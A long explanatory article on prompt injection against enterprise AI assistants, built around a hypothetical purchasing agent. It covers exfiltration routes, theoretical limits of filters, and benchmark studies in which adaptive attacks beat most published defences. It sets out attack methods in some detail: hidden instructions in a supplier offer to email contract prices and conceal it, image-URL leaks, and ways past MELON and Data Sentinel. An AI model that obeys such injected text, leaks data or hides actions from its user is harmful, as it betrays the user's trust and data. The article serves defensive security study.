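# Hidden Security Vulnerabilities in Enterprise AI Systems That Look Secure in Demonstrations

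## How enterprise AI assistants work and how they are attacked

An enterprise AI assistant uses a language model to answer questions or do tasks with a company's own documents, messages and software. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word and PowerPoint, is a well-known example. Many of these assistants are also agents, meaning that the model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools such as a search function or an email account. Companies often judge an assistant by a demonstration or a short trial, in which a cooperative user gives it clean data. In daily use, the assistant also reads text from outsiders, some of whom may want to obtain the company's data or steer what the assistant does.

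The language model takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around it does everything else, including searching files and sending email. Most of the vulnerabilities are in how that software provides the model's input and what it does with the model's output.

### One request, from question to answer

A hypothetical pump manufacturer has an AI purchasing assistant that can read supplier offers, search the company's contract archive, and send email. A buyer asks it which of this month's three offers for steel castings is best, given what the company pays now.

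The model's input starts with the system prompt, followed by that question. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the operator, which here might describe the purchasing job and set a spending limit. The software then finds material relevant to the question and copies it into the input, a step engineers call retrieval. Microsoft, which calls this "grounding", says that Copilot's software adds content from the user's files and messages to the prompt, sends the enlarged prompt to the model, and returns the response to the app.

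The model receives the system prompt, the question, the contract passages and the offers as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Chat messages that appear separately on screen are also joined into one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation explains that special tokens often mark who is speaking. These markers do not reliably stop a model from acting on an instruction in the wrong part of the text.

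The model may now answer, or it may call a tool. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a search of the contract archive for "castings". The surrounding software runs the call, adds the result to the text and gives the whole thing back to the model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, describe the model's input at step t in a form that simplifies to this:

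Hₜ = (s, u, a₁ … aₜ₋₁, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's task, each a is an earlier action of the model, and each o is the result of that action, such as a document, an email, a web page or a database record. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call. He et al. treat s and u as trusted and every o as untrusted. Once a supplier's text enters as an o, it remains part of the input at every later step, including when the model decides whether to send an email.

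Finally, the application displays the model's text as a formatted page with tables, links and sometimes pictures. It normally doesn't show the tool calls or their results, as Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Will the User Ever Know?*, so the buyer judges the work by the final text alone.

Different people can write to different parts of this process, while nearly all of it runs on the buyer's authority:

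| Part of the request | Who can write it | Whose authority it uses |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The vendor or the company's IT staff | The operator's |
| Question | The buyer | The buyer's |
| Contracts from the archive | Colleagues, and suppliers whose wording went into the contracts | The buyer's right to read |
| Offers | Any supplier, including one that the company has never dealt with | The buyer's right to read |
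| Tool calls | The model, under the influence of all the text above | The buyer's right to search and to send |
| Displayed answer | The model, under the same influence | The buyer's browser, which may fetch pictures from outside |

Vendors' assurances usually concern the right-hand column. Microsoft limits Copilot's access to what the signed-in user may already open, so a buyer who cannot open the payroll folder cannot reach it through Copilot either. This is a real restriction on the buyer, but the text of an offer comes from someone else. In a post on its defences, Microsoft (2025) notes that attacks through outside content rely on the application having the same access as the user. If a supplier's document steers the purchasing assistant, the assistant acts with the buyer's rights, including the right to read what the company pays the supplier's competitors.

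None of this comes up when the vendor demonstrates the purchasing assistant, because the vendor wrote the three offers in the folder. The assistant reads them, looks up the current contract, points out that the cheapest offer excludes delivery, ranks all three and emails the leading supplier a sensible question about lead times. Every step is correct, but the assistant has read only text written by people who wanted it to succeed.

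### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The term dates from September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

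The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the problem after SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs any commands it contains. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of the security weaknesses in language-model applications to the same cause, the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

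Goodside typed the trick directly into the prompt, which makes it a direct prompt injection. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, an attacker places instructions in content that someone else's assistant is likely to read. They described passive delivery, where the instructions sit in a web page or code repository until a search retrieves them, and active delivery, where the attacker emails them to a person whose assistant processes the mail. They showed that such attacks worked on real products. For example, text on a web page that was invisible to the user could steer the Bing chat sidebar when the user asked about that page. Instructions placed in a supplier's offer would be active delivery, which is unusually easy here because the company has asked suppliers to send documents.

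In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce something its safety rules forbid. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and NIST classes it as a kind of direct attack. But Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, separates jailbreaking from prompt injection because developers who confuse them tend to think the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer, and so ignore prompt injection.

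A buyer who gets the purchasing assistant to write out a recipe for explosives has jailbroken it. A buyer who types an order to disregard the operator's spending limit is attempting direct injection. When a supplier hides an order inside an offer, the injection is indirect, and the buyer has done nothing wrong and may well be the victim. He et al. observe that refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, whereas under indirect injection the user's task is still legitimate and the agent should complete it. If the assistant abandoned the comparison whenever one offer looked suspicious, any supplier could bring purchasing to a halt.

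Injected text does not have to look like a command. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through a plausible pretext. OpenAI gives the example of a 2025 email, reported by outside researchers, that was written as a routine follow-up about a restructuring and stated that the reader's assistant was authorized to process employee details. The attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. OpenAI also reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT now fail because it has trained the model to refuse them.

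### The lethal trifecta

What a successful injection can do depends on what the assistant can access. Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An assistant with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. The purchasing assistant has all three through its contract archive, its suppliers' offers and its email account, which are also the features that make it useful. Willison noted in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025) that Microsoft 365 Copilot had the same combination in the 2025 EchoLeak flaw.

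By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft. The vendors had fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. This fix is harder to apply when a company connects tools from several vendors to one model, because the dangerous combination may exist only at that company, and no vendor has examined it.

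The trifecta describes which attacks are possible, but not how likely they are to succeed. Willison wrote in 2025 that a model told by a web page to email out private data would very probably do so, but OpenAI's more recent account suggests that blunt attempts now succeed far less often. The trifecta also covers only data theft. OpenAI uses a wider scheme in which an attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sending email is a sink even when the message contains no secrets. Microsoft describes an assistant tricked into sending fraudulent links to the user's colleagues, in messages that pass the usual checks because they come from the user's account. A dishonest supplier could also add text to its offer that pushes it to the top of an assistant's ranking, which requires no private data and no way to send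 data out, only an assistant that reads the offer.

### How data gets out

Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it. The email tool is the obvious route in the purchasing example, but an ordinary web address also works. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that when a browser requests a page, it sends the site the full address, and that sites commonly log these requests. An address can include extra text after the site's name. If the model writes an address that points to an attacker's server and ends in the price the company pays for castings, anyone who requests that address sends the price to the attacker's log.

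If the answer contains a picture, the request happens without a click. Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the application converts into formatted text and pictures. To show a picture, the buyer's browser must fetch it from the address the model wrote, and it does so as soon as the answer appears. Microsoft lists three other channels. The model can display a link, which leaks the data if the user clicks on it. It can use a tool directly, for example to write to a public code repository. It can also signal covertly by calling or not calling a certain tool. An attacker who can observe this learns one bit, a yes or a no, each time.

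Some links also leak data without a click. To show previews, chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch any address that appears in a conversation. A chatbot can therefore give the data away just by posting a link in such a conversation, as Willison (2024) discusses in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*.

Removing the purchasing assistant's access to email would therefore not be enough to prevent data leaks if its answer window loaded images from any site. Allowing images only from approved sites reduces the risk, but OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request to an approved address can still end at the attacker's server.

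### A hostile offer

Suppose the company buys the purchasing assistant, and some months later a fourth supplier sends an offer. It looks like the others but contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background, addressed to whatever software processes the file. The paragraph is worded as a routine step in checking quotations, but it is a request to send the prices in the current castings contract to an outside email address and not mention this in the comparison.

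The buyer asks the same question as in the demonstration. The software extracts the text of all four offers without its colour, so the white paragraph now looks like any other. If the model follows the instructions in it, the assistant searches the contract archive with the buyer's access rights, emails the prices from the buyer's account and then finishes the comparison. The buyer sees an accurate comparison, with the four offers in a sensible order and a correct warning about delivery charges, but nothing about the email.

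Hidden text of this kind is common on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that about 87% of the injections it identified in web pages were invisible to readers. Many were not attacks, since site owners also use such text to protect their data or detect AI bots. The study also found that models were more susceptible when software converted a page to plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden.

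Researchers have also tested attacks that leave the user with a normal-looking summary. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest whose entrants had to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any clue in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message leads the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it, so the user receives a harmless summary of the rest. Unlike a real supplier, the contestants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. The supplier in the purchasing example would have to guess what tools the assistant has, or find out some other way. A buyer who suspected something could often check the agent's record of tool calls, which most interfaces make available,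 but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

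## Why a successful demonstration says little about security

The purchasing assistant that emailed out the castings prices had ranked three offers correctly in the demonstration. Its model and settings were the same both times, and only the documents had changed. A product's security depends on how it handles the worst input an attacker can find and deliver, and demonstrations rarely include such input.

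### Friendly inputs and the worst input

A sample is a fair guide to ordinary quality. If the assistant reads 50 typical offers and gets the delivery terms right in 48, the buyer can expect similar accuracy next month, because suppliers will write their offers in much the same way. That assumption fails with a hostile supplier, which can draft many versions of its offer and send the one that seems most likely to work.

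*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) distinguishes the distribution of inputs in a test from the distribution in real use. If a product fails only on a small set of inputs, the test may almost never draw from that set, while an attacker draws only from it. A test without failures therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use, unless there is a separate reason to think the two distributions are similar.

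Security researchers therefore use a stricter standard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that a defence counts as robust only if the strongest attackers, who know its design and have plenty of computing power, cannot reliably get past it. Most of the defences examined in the paper had looked sound against fixed lists of attacks but failed this standard.

The imbalance between attackers and defenders is older than AI. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a defender, Brian, who gets ten million hours of testing a year and finds 100,000 bugs. An attacker, Paddy, finds one. The chance that Brian has also found Paddy's bug is only 10%, because different testers find different bugs in a large program. The example assumes a very large number of unrelated flaws. If training makes a model resist a whole family of injections, the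 defender does much better than Brian.

Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to judging security by whether a break is possible. On this view, defenders win when an attack costs more than it earns. The objection is fair in the case of the pump manufacturer, whose suppliers cannot see the assistant, have to guess what tools it has and could lose a customer if someone notices. The worst possible offer may therefore never arrive. But the buyer then needs to know how much effort a working attack takes, and a demonstration doesn't show this because nobody there has tried to find one.

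### Instructions and data in one stream

A company might hope for a fixed rule that the system treats everything in a supplier's document as information, never as instructions. Databases enforce such a rule through parameterised queries, the standard fix for SQL injection.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models do not separate instructions from data as databases do. A database engine uses different operations to carry out instructions and to store or look up data, whereas a language model processes all of its text in the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can train the model to prioritise its instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan that text for attacks. David C sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology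 lacks, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Blocking known phrases is a particularly weak defence because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Models can still learn to treat instructions and data differently. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposes a measure of how well they do this. The tester places an unrelated instruction in the part of the input meant for instructions, then in the part meant for data, and compares the two outputs. A model scores zero if it responds identically, and high if it carries out the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the separation into the architecture by representing a word differently inside the model depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Developers can therefore improve the separation, but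 ordinary models have no mechanism that makes it complete.

Even complete separation would leave some attacks possible. A supplier could put a false bank account number in its offer as plain data, and the assistant could copy it into a payment form while obeying only the buyer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the more general point that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

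### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the idea with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the debugging output over the billing information, which Tymshare lost.

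Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when they later gave the compiler the extra permission, and to notice this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The purchasing assistant could go wrong in the same way. If the vendor demonstrates it without an email account and the company later connects one, an instruction hidden in an offer can make the assistant email prices outside the company, even though its code hasn't changed.

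Hardy's remedy was to have the compiler use a separate credential for each file, called a capability, which identifies the file and grants the right to write to it. The user supplies the capability for the debugging file, so the compiler never applies its own authority to a user's request by accident. A language model is harder to fix because an attacker can write the text it uses to work out whose request it is serving. David C advises companies to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the assistant's tools. If a company cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

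### What theorists have proved

Several papers turn parts of this argument into mathematics, and some of their titles are stronger than their theorems.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that meet three conditions. Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal representations, no tamper-proof label records where each piece came from, and decisions such as whether to call a tool come out of that same computation. Suppose an ideal detector has to tell from a representation alone whether the text behind it was trusted, with both equally likely. Its error rate is

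P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text look identical inside the model and 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. Training cannot close the gap with certainty, because it uses a finite number of examples while an attacker can encode the same content in an unlimited number of ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working only inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

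The lack of a security guarantee does not show that an attack would work. In a small test by Pant and colleagues, two open models refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques. Their definition of security is also an imperfect fit for the problem. It requires a model's decisions about tools and refusals to stay the same when someone re-encodes untrusted text without changing its meaning, so a model that obeyed every hidden order in every encoding would satisfy it. The theorem does not cover systems in which separate software decides whether a tool may run.

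Companies often add a filter that screens text before the model sees it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter of this kind can work. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that nobody can read without doing a set amount of computation. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside the puzzle. The model has time to open it and comply, but the filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the model behaves exactly as the proof requires. Ball and colleagues accept that this behavior may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have repeatedly foreshadowed real attacks.

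Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite string, a filter on its output can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm gives the right verdict on every possible text. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever perform a harmful action. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already used a similar result in *LLM Censorship* to argue against filtering by meaning.

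Real models stop at a length limit, however, and Amer and colleagues note that a perfect filter then exists in principle, though it may require great resources. Glukhov and colleagues likewise concede that undecidability does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Amer and colleagues also prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it can observe and stop every action. The pump manufacturer could enforce a ban on emails to addresses outside an approved list this way, but not a ban on sending anything the buyer would object to.

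In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) doubt that hidden instructions are the right thing to look for. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should comply depends on whether the head really did. If an agent has exactly the same information in an honest case and a fraudulent one, it must act with the same probability q in both. It therefore carries out the fraud with probability q and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − q, so making one error less common makes the other more common.

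Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such a pair of cases need not always exist, because the agent could ask the department head or check a cryptographic signature. But examining the text more closely doesn't help much. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed an authority that the user might not have given. Two classifiers built to detect injections scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers had only the emails, which didn't contain the information needed to judge the claim, namely what the user had authorised.

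### The arithmetic of clean trials

None of these proofs gives the rate at which attacks succeed on a real product, so a careful company might try to measure it. Suppose its staff write 20 hostile offers, feed them to the purchasing assistant, and see no failures. If the assistant fails on a share p of such offers, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

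p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a system has no failures in 20 trials, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 14%. If the true rate were higher than that, 20 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for small drug trials, where researchers may be tempted to call a treatment harmless because none of a handful of patients had a bad reaction. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies it to an AI evaluation that had no failures in 20 trials. The paper reports an upper limit of 0.1391 under the sampling used and does not claim that the true rate is zero.

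Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2% and k = 1,000, the probability is about 86%. An attacker can send a thousand emails with little effort, but a thousand offers from one supplier would attract attention, so the relevant k depends on how outsiders reach the assistant. The table shows how easily a product with this 0.2% failure rate would pass a test.

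| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a product with a 0.2% failure rate passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 14% | 96% |
| 100 | 3% | 82% |
| 300 | 1% | 55% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 5% |

Clean results are still useful, as Kaur argues, because a few hundred independent trials without a failure are good evidence against failures as common as one in a hundred. But independent trials are hard to get. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, and variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together. To account for this, Kaur divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, 300 trials give about as much information as 88 independent ones. Kaur counts an expert's hundred attempts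 as one trial if each attempt is based on what happened in the last. A second trial would need a different tester or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

These corrections do not solve the main problem, which is that p depends on who writes the inputs as well as on the product. The 14% bound applies only to offers like the 20 that the staff wrote, so it does not cover a supplier who tries something new. The value of p also changes during an attack. An attacker who learns from each failure may do far better than the second formula predicts, while one who resends the same failed email a thousand times may never succeed.

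Amer and colleagues put a lower bound on the expected loss from attacks. If a share α of uses come from an attacker who succeeds with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ, however rarely the safeguards fail on average. Suppose one offer in a thousand is hostile, half of the hostile offers succeed, and each success leaks a price list, costing the pump manufacturer $200,000. The expected loss is then at least $100 for every offer the assistant reads, even if it handles the other 999 perfectly.

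A demonstration with no hostile input is weaker evidence than any row of the table. Kaur compares how often a test would expose a problem in an unsafe product, q₁, with how often it would do so in an acceptable one, q₀. After n clean runs, the odds that the product is unsafe change by a factor of

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign would break 90% of unsafe products and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a product, the odds that the product is unsafe fall to one-ninth of what they were. A demonstration without attacks would break neither kind of product through prompt injection, so it leaves those odds unchanged. However many times the buyer watches the three-offer demonstration, they have no more reason than before to trust the assistant with a hostile offer.

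### What a demonstration hides

Several ordinary features of demonstrations, none of them dishonest, keep security problems out of sight.

- The vendor curates the data, so the assistant reads nothing that an outsider wrote.
- The test account has few permissions. An assistant that can open only a sample folder cannot reveal the payroll, however badly it behaves. On a real account it can reach whatever the buyer can, including files that the company has shared too widely by mistake.
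- There are few connections to the outside. The email tool may deliver to a dummy mailbox, or be switched off, which removes one of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.
- If the presenter includes an attack at all, it usually gets one attempt. The vendor may well know beforehand that it fails, and nobody rewrites it and tries again.
- The audience judges success by the visible answer. An accurate comparison of offers can appear on screen after the assistant has emailed the prices elsewhere.

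The visible answer can also mislead when an attack fails. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes a model that treats injected text as part of the data from one that suppresses it. Neither obeys the attacker, and both can produce a plausible answer. But a supplier's offer might include a legitimate sentence that resembles an instruction, such as a request to add 4% for orders under a tonne. A model that suppressed that sentence would get the price wrong, and the buyer would see a tidy table either way.

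### What a demonstration does establish

A vendor can fairly reply that a demonstration is meant to show that a product is useful. A purchasing assistant that cannot compare three honest offers is not worth securing, and most products that fail in business probably fail for similar reasons. The demonstration shows that the software can find the contracts, the model can do the job on at least some realistic documents, and the tools work.

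A demonstration can reveal a security problem, but it cannot rule one out. For example, the assistant might obey an instruction in a document while the buyer is watching, and do so again on a second run. Kaur notes that reproducing a failure shows that the system is capable of it, while any number of clean runs provides almost no evidence on that question if failures are rare.

A buyer can learn something about security even from a flawless demonstration by noting which tools the assistant uses. In this one, it searched the contract archive and emailed a supplier without asking anyone for approval. After a successful injection, an attacker would control those same tools, which the demonstration has shown to work.

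## Experiments comparing fixed tests with attackers who adapt

Resisting a list of known attacks is a harder test than a demonstration. Researchers check how much it shows by testing the same defence twice. The first test is static and uses attacks written without regard to the defence. In the second, an attacker watches how the defended system responds and revises each attack. If attacks succeed much more often in the second test, the defence did well in the first partly because the attacker did not adapt.

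Image-recognition research had the same problem earlier. Nasr and colleagues recall that leading conferences published many defences against pictures altered to fool a classifier, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. They think testing of language-model defences is now worse than testing of image defences was a decade ago, because many developers reuse stored attack prompts that worked on older models.

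### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of the experiments use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does jobs for a user while an attacker tries to divert it. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the set with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Of the user tasks, 40 take place in an office workspace (email, a calendar and files), 21 in the chat program Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking.

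Each security case pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the action the attacker wants. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to send calendar entries to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the benchmark places such instructions where text from outsiders would naturally appear, in an email body or a file. After the agent stops, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money, so scoring doesn't depend on another language model's judgment. The benchmark also gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary request to check that the agent can do it.

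The attack success rate is the share of cases in which that program finds the attacker's action completed. Researchers usually also report how many user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks and how many it completes under attack. Without these figures, an agent that did nothing would look perfectly secure, because its attack success rate would be zero.

The benchmark's weak point is its original attacks, which are templates that the tester fills in with the injection task. One is worded to cancel earlier instructions, one imitates a system message, one is an announcement of something important, and one adds the user's and model's names to make that announcement more convincing. *AgentDojo* calls them "relatively simple" and suggests adding stronger ones.

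Many developers have since reported near-zero success rates for these templates. For example, in *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to find and delete injected text before the agent read it. At least one of the four templates worked for 55% of the attacker's goals without the defence, and for 0% when GPT-4.1 was the second model. They report that the defence also withstood attacks designed to get around it, but the strength of such evidence depends on how hard the attacker tried.

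### How an adaptive attack works

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop: propose candidate texts, score what the system does with each, select the most promising, and update the method for proposing more. Someone attacking the purchasing assistant might write eight versions of the white paragraph and run each through a copy of the product. The assistant might ignore six, search the contract archive in response to the seventh, and draft an email in response to the eighth before stopping. The attacker would then rewrite the two that got furthest.

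If the attacker learns only whether an attack succeeded, and every early attempt fails, the attacker can't tell which attempts were more promising, and the search is no better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a language model read the agent's output and grade each failed attempt from 1 to 10.

Nasr and colleagues tried four families of attack. One family, gradient attacks, requires access to the model's internals. These attacks calculate how changing each token would affect the chance of the output the attacker wants, and swap tokens accordingly. The best-known method, GCG, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to tune a 20-token suffix. The researchers consider gradient attacks unreliable for language models because a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects.

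In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favor attacks that scored well. Nasr and colleagues gave this model 32 sessions per case, with five attempts per session. Search attacks keep a pool of past attempts and prompt a language model to write variations on the best ones, without changing its weights. The experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this and allowed up to 800 queries per scenario.

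In the last family, people write the attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants entered an attack, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and tried again. Shorter attacks scored higher, so contestants had a reason to keep refining an attack after it had worked.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

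In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published tests of these methods on 12 defences, ten aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaking. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the defences change only the prompt. RPO, a jailbreak defence, adds wording tuned to block known attacks, and the reinforcement-learning attack got past it 98% of the time. Spotlighting marks the text so the model can tell which parts to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Successful attacks typically presented the malicious action as a step the assistant had to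 complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, since the model takes the extra step to fulfil that request.

Training models to resist attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to disregard instructions in data. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, an earlier defence of the same type, failed in every case tested, and so did Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks.

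Four of the defences were filters that classify text as safe or hostile. The search attack, which had access to the filter's verdict and confidence score, beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate messages.

MELON and Data Sentinel relied on something the attacker was not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the documents. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call because it probably came from the documents. The search attack was not designed for MELON, but it succeeded against it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. Once the attacker knew how MELON worked, it wrote instructions that applied only when the model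 was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the outside text. Attackers got past Data Sentinel by redefining the user's task instead of replacing it.

The results also depended heavily on the underlying model, as this selection shows:

| Defence | Model | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed with no attack |
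|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 | 66% |

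The 1% figure for Spotlighting came from pairing it with MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted the fixed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack. PIGuard made the search attack succeed less often, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

The zeros for GPT-5 Mini do not show that the defences work, because the fixed attack never succeeded on that model even without a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark that generates fresh attacks, found the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence. Its own attacks succeeded at significant rates against most of the defences that had suppressed the fixed attack.

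GPT-5 Mini nevertheless resisted the search attack better than the other models, especially with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken it too, but they did not test this.

The two attack columns also measure different things. The fixed attack gets one try per scenario, while the search attack gets up to 800 and needs only one to succeed, so some of the rise comes from the extra tries alone. The contest shows how much the two measures can differ. In its Spotlighting challenge, about 44% of the texts submitted against Gemini 2.5 Flash worked, and fewer than 1% of those against GPT-5 Mini, yet the contestants collectively beat every challenge. The rate per submission is more useful to a company that expects one clumsy attempt, and the rate per scenario to one that expects many determined attackers.

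People also found weaknesses that the search attack missed. At least one contestant broke each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, while the search attack broke 69% of them. This compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack.

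*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* reported the same finding in March 2025, before Nasr and colleagues. It tested eight defences with adaptive attacks, which got past each one more than half the time. The adaptive attacks succeeded even more often than the fixed attacks had with no defence in place.

### Why the defences fail

In June 2026, He and colleagues repeated the comparison with two small open models and seven defences, most of which Nasr and colleagues had also tested. For each defence, they recorded the success rate of the most effective attack. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

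The fixed attacks ran on 420 AgentDojo cases, but the adaptive attacks, which are expensive, ran on only 40. He and colleagues chose those 40 because the undefended model had already failed on them, so the rise in attack success may be partly because those cases were harder to defend.

Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the same cases is fairer. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over five types of fixed attack and six types of adaptive attack. The last row shows He and colleagues' own defence.

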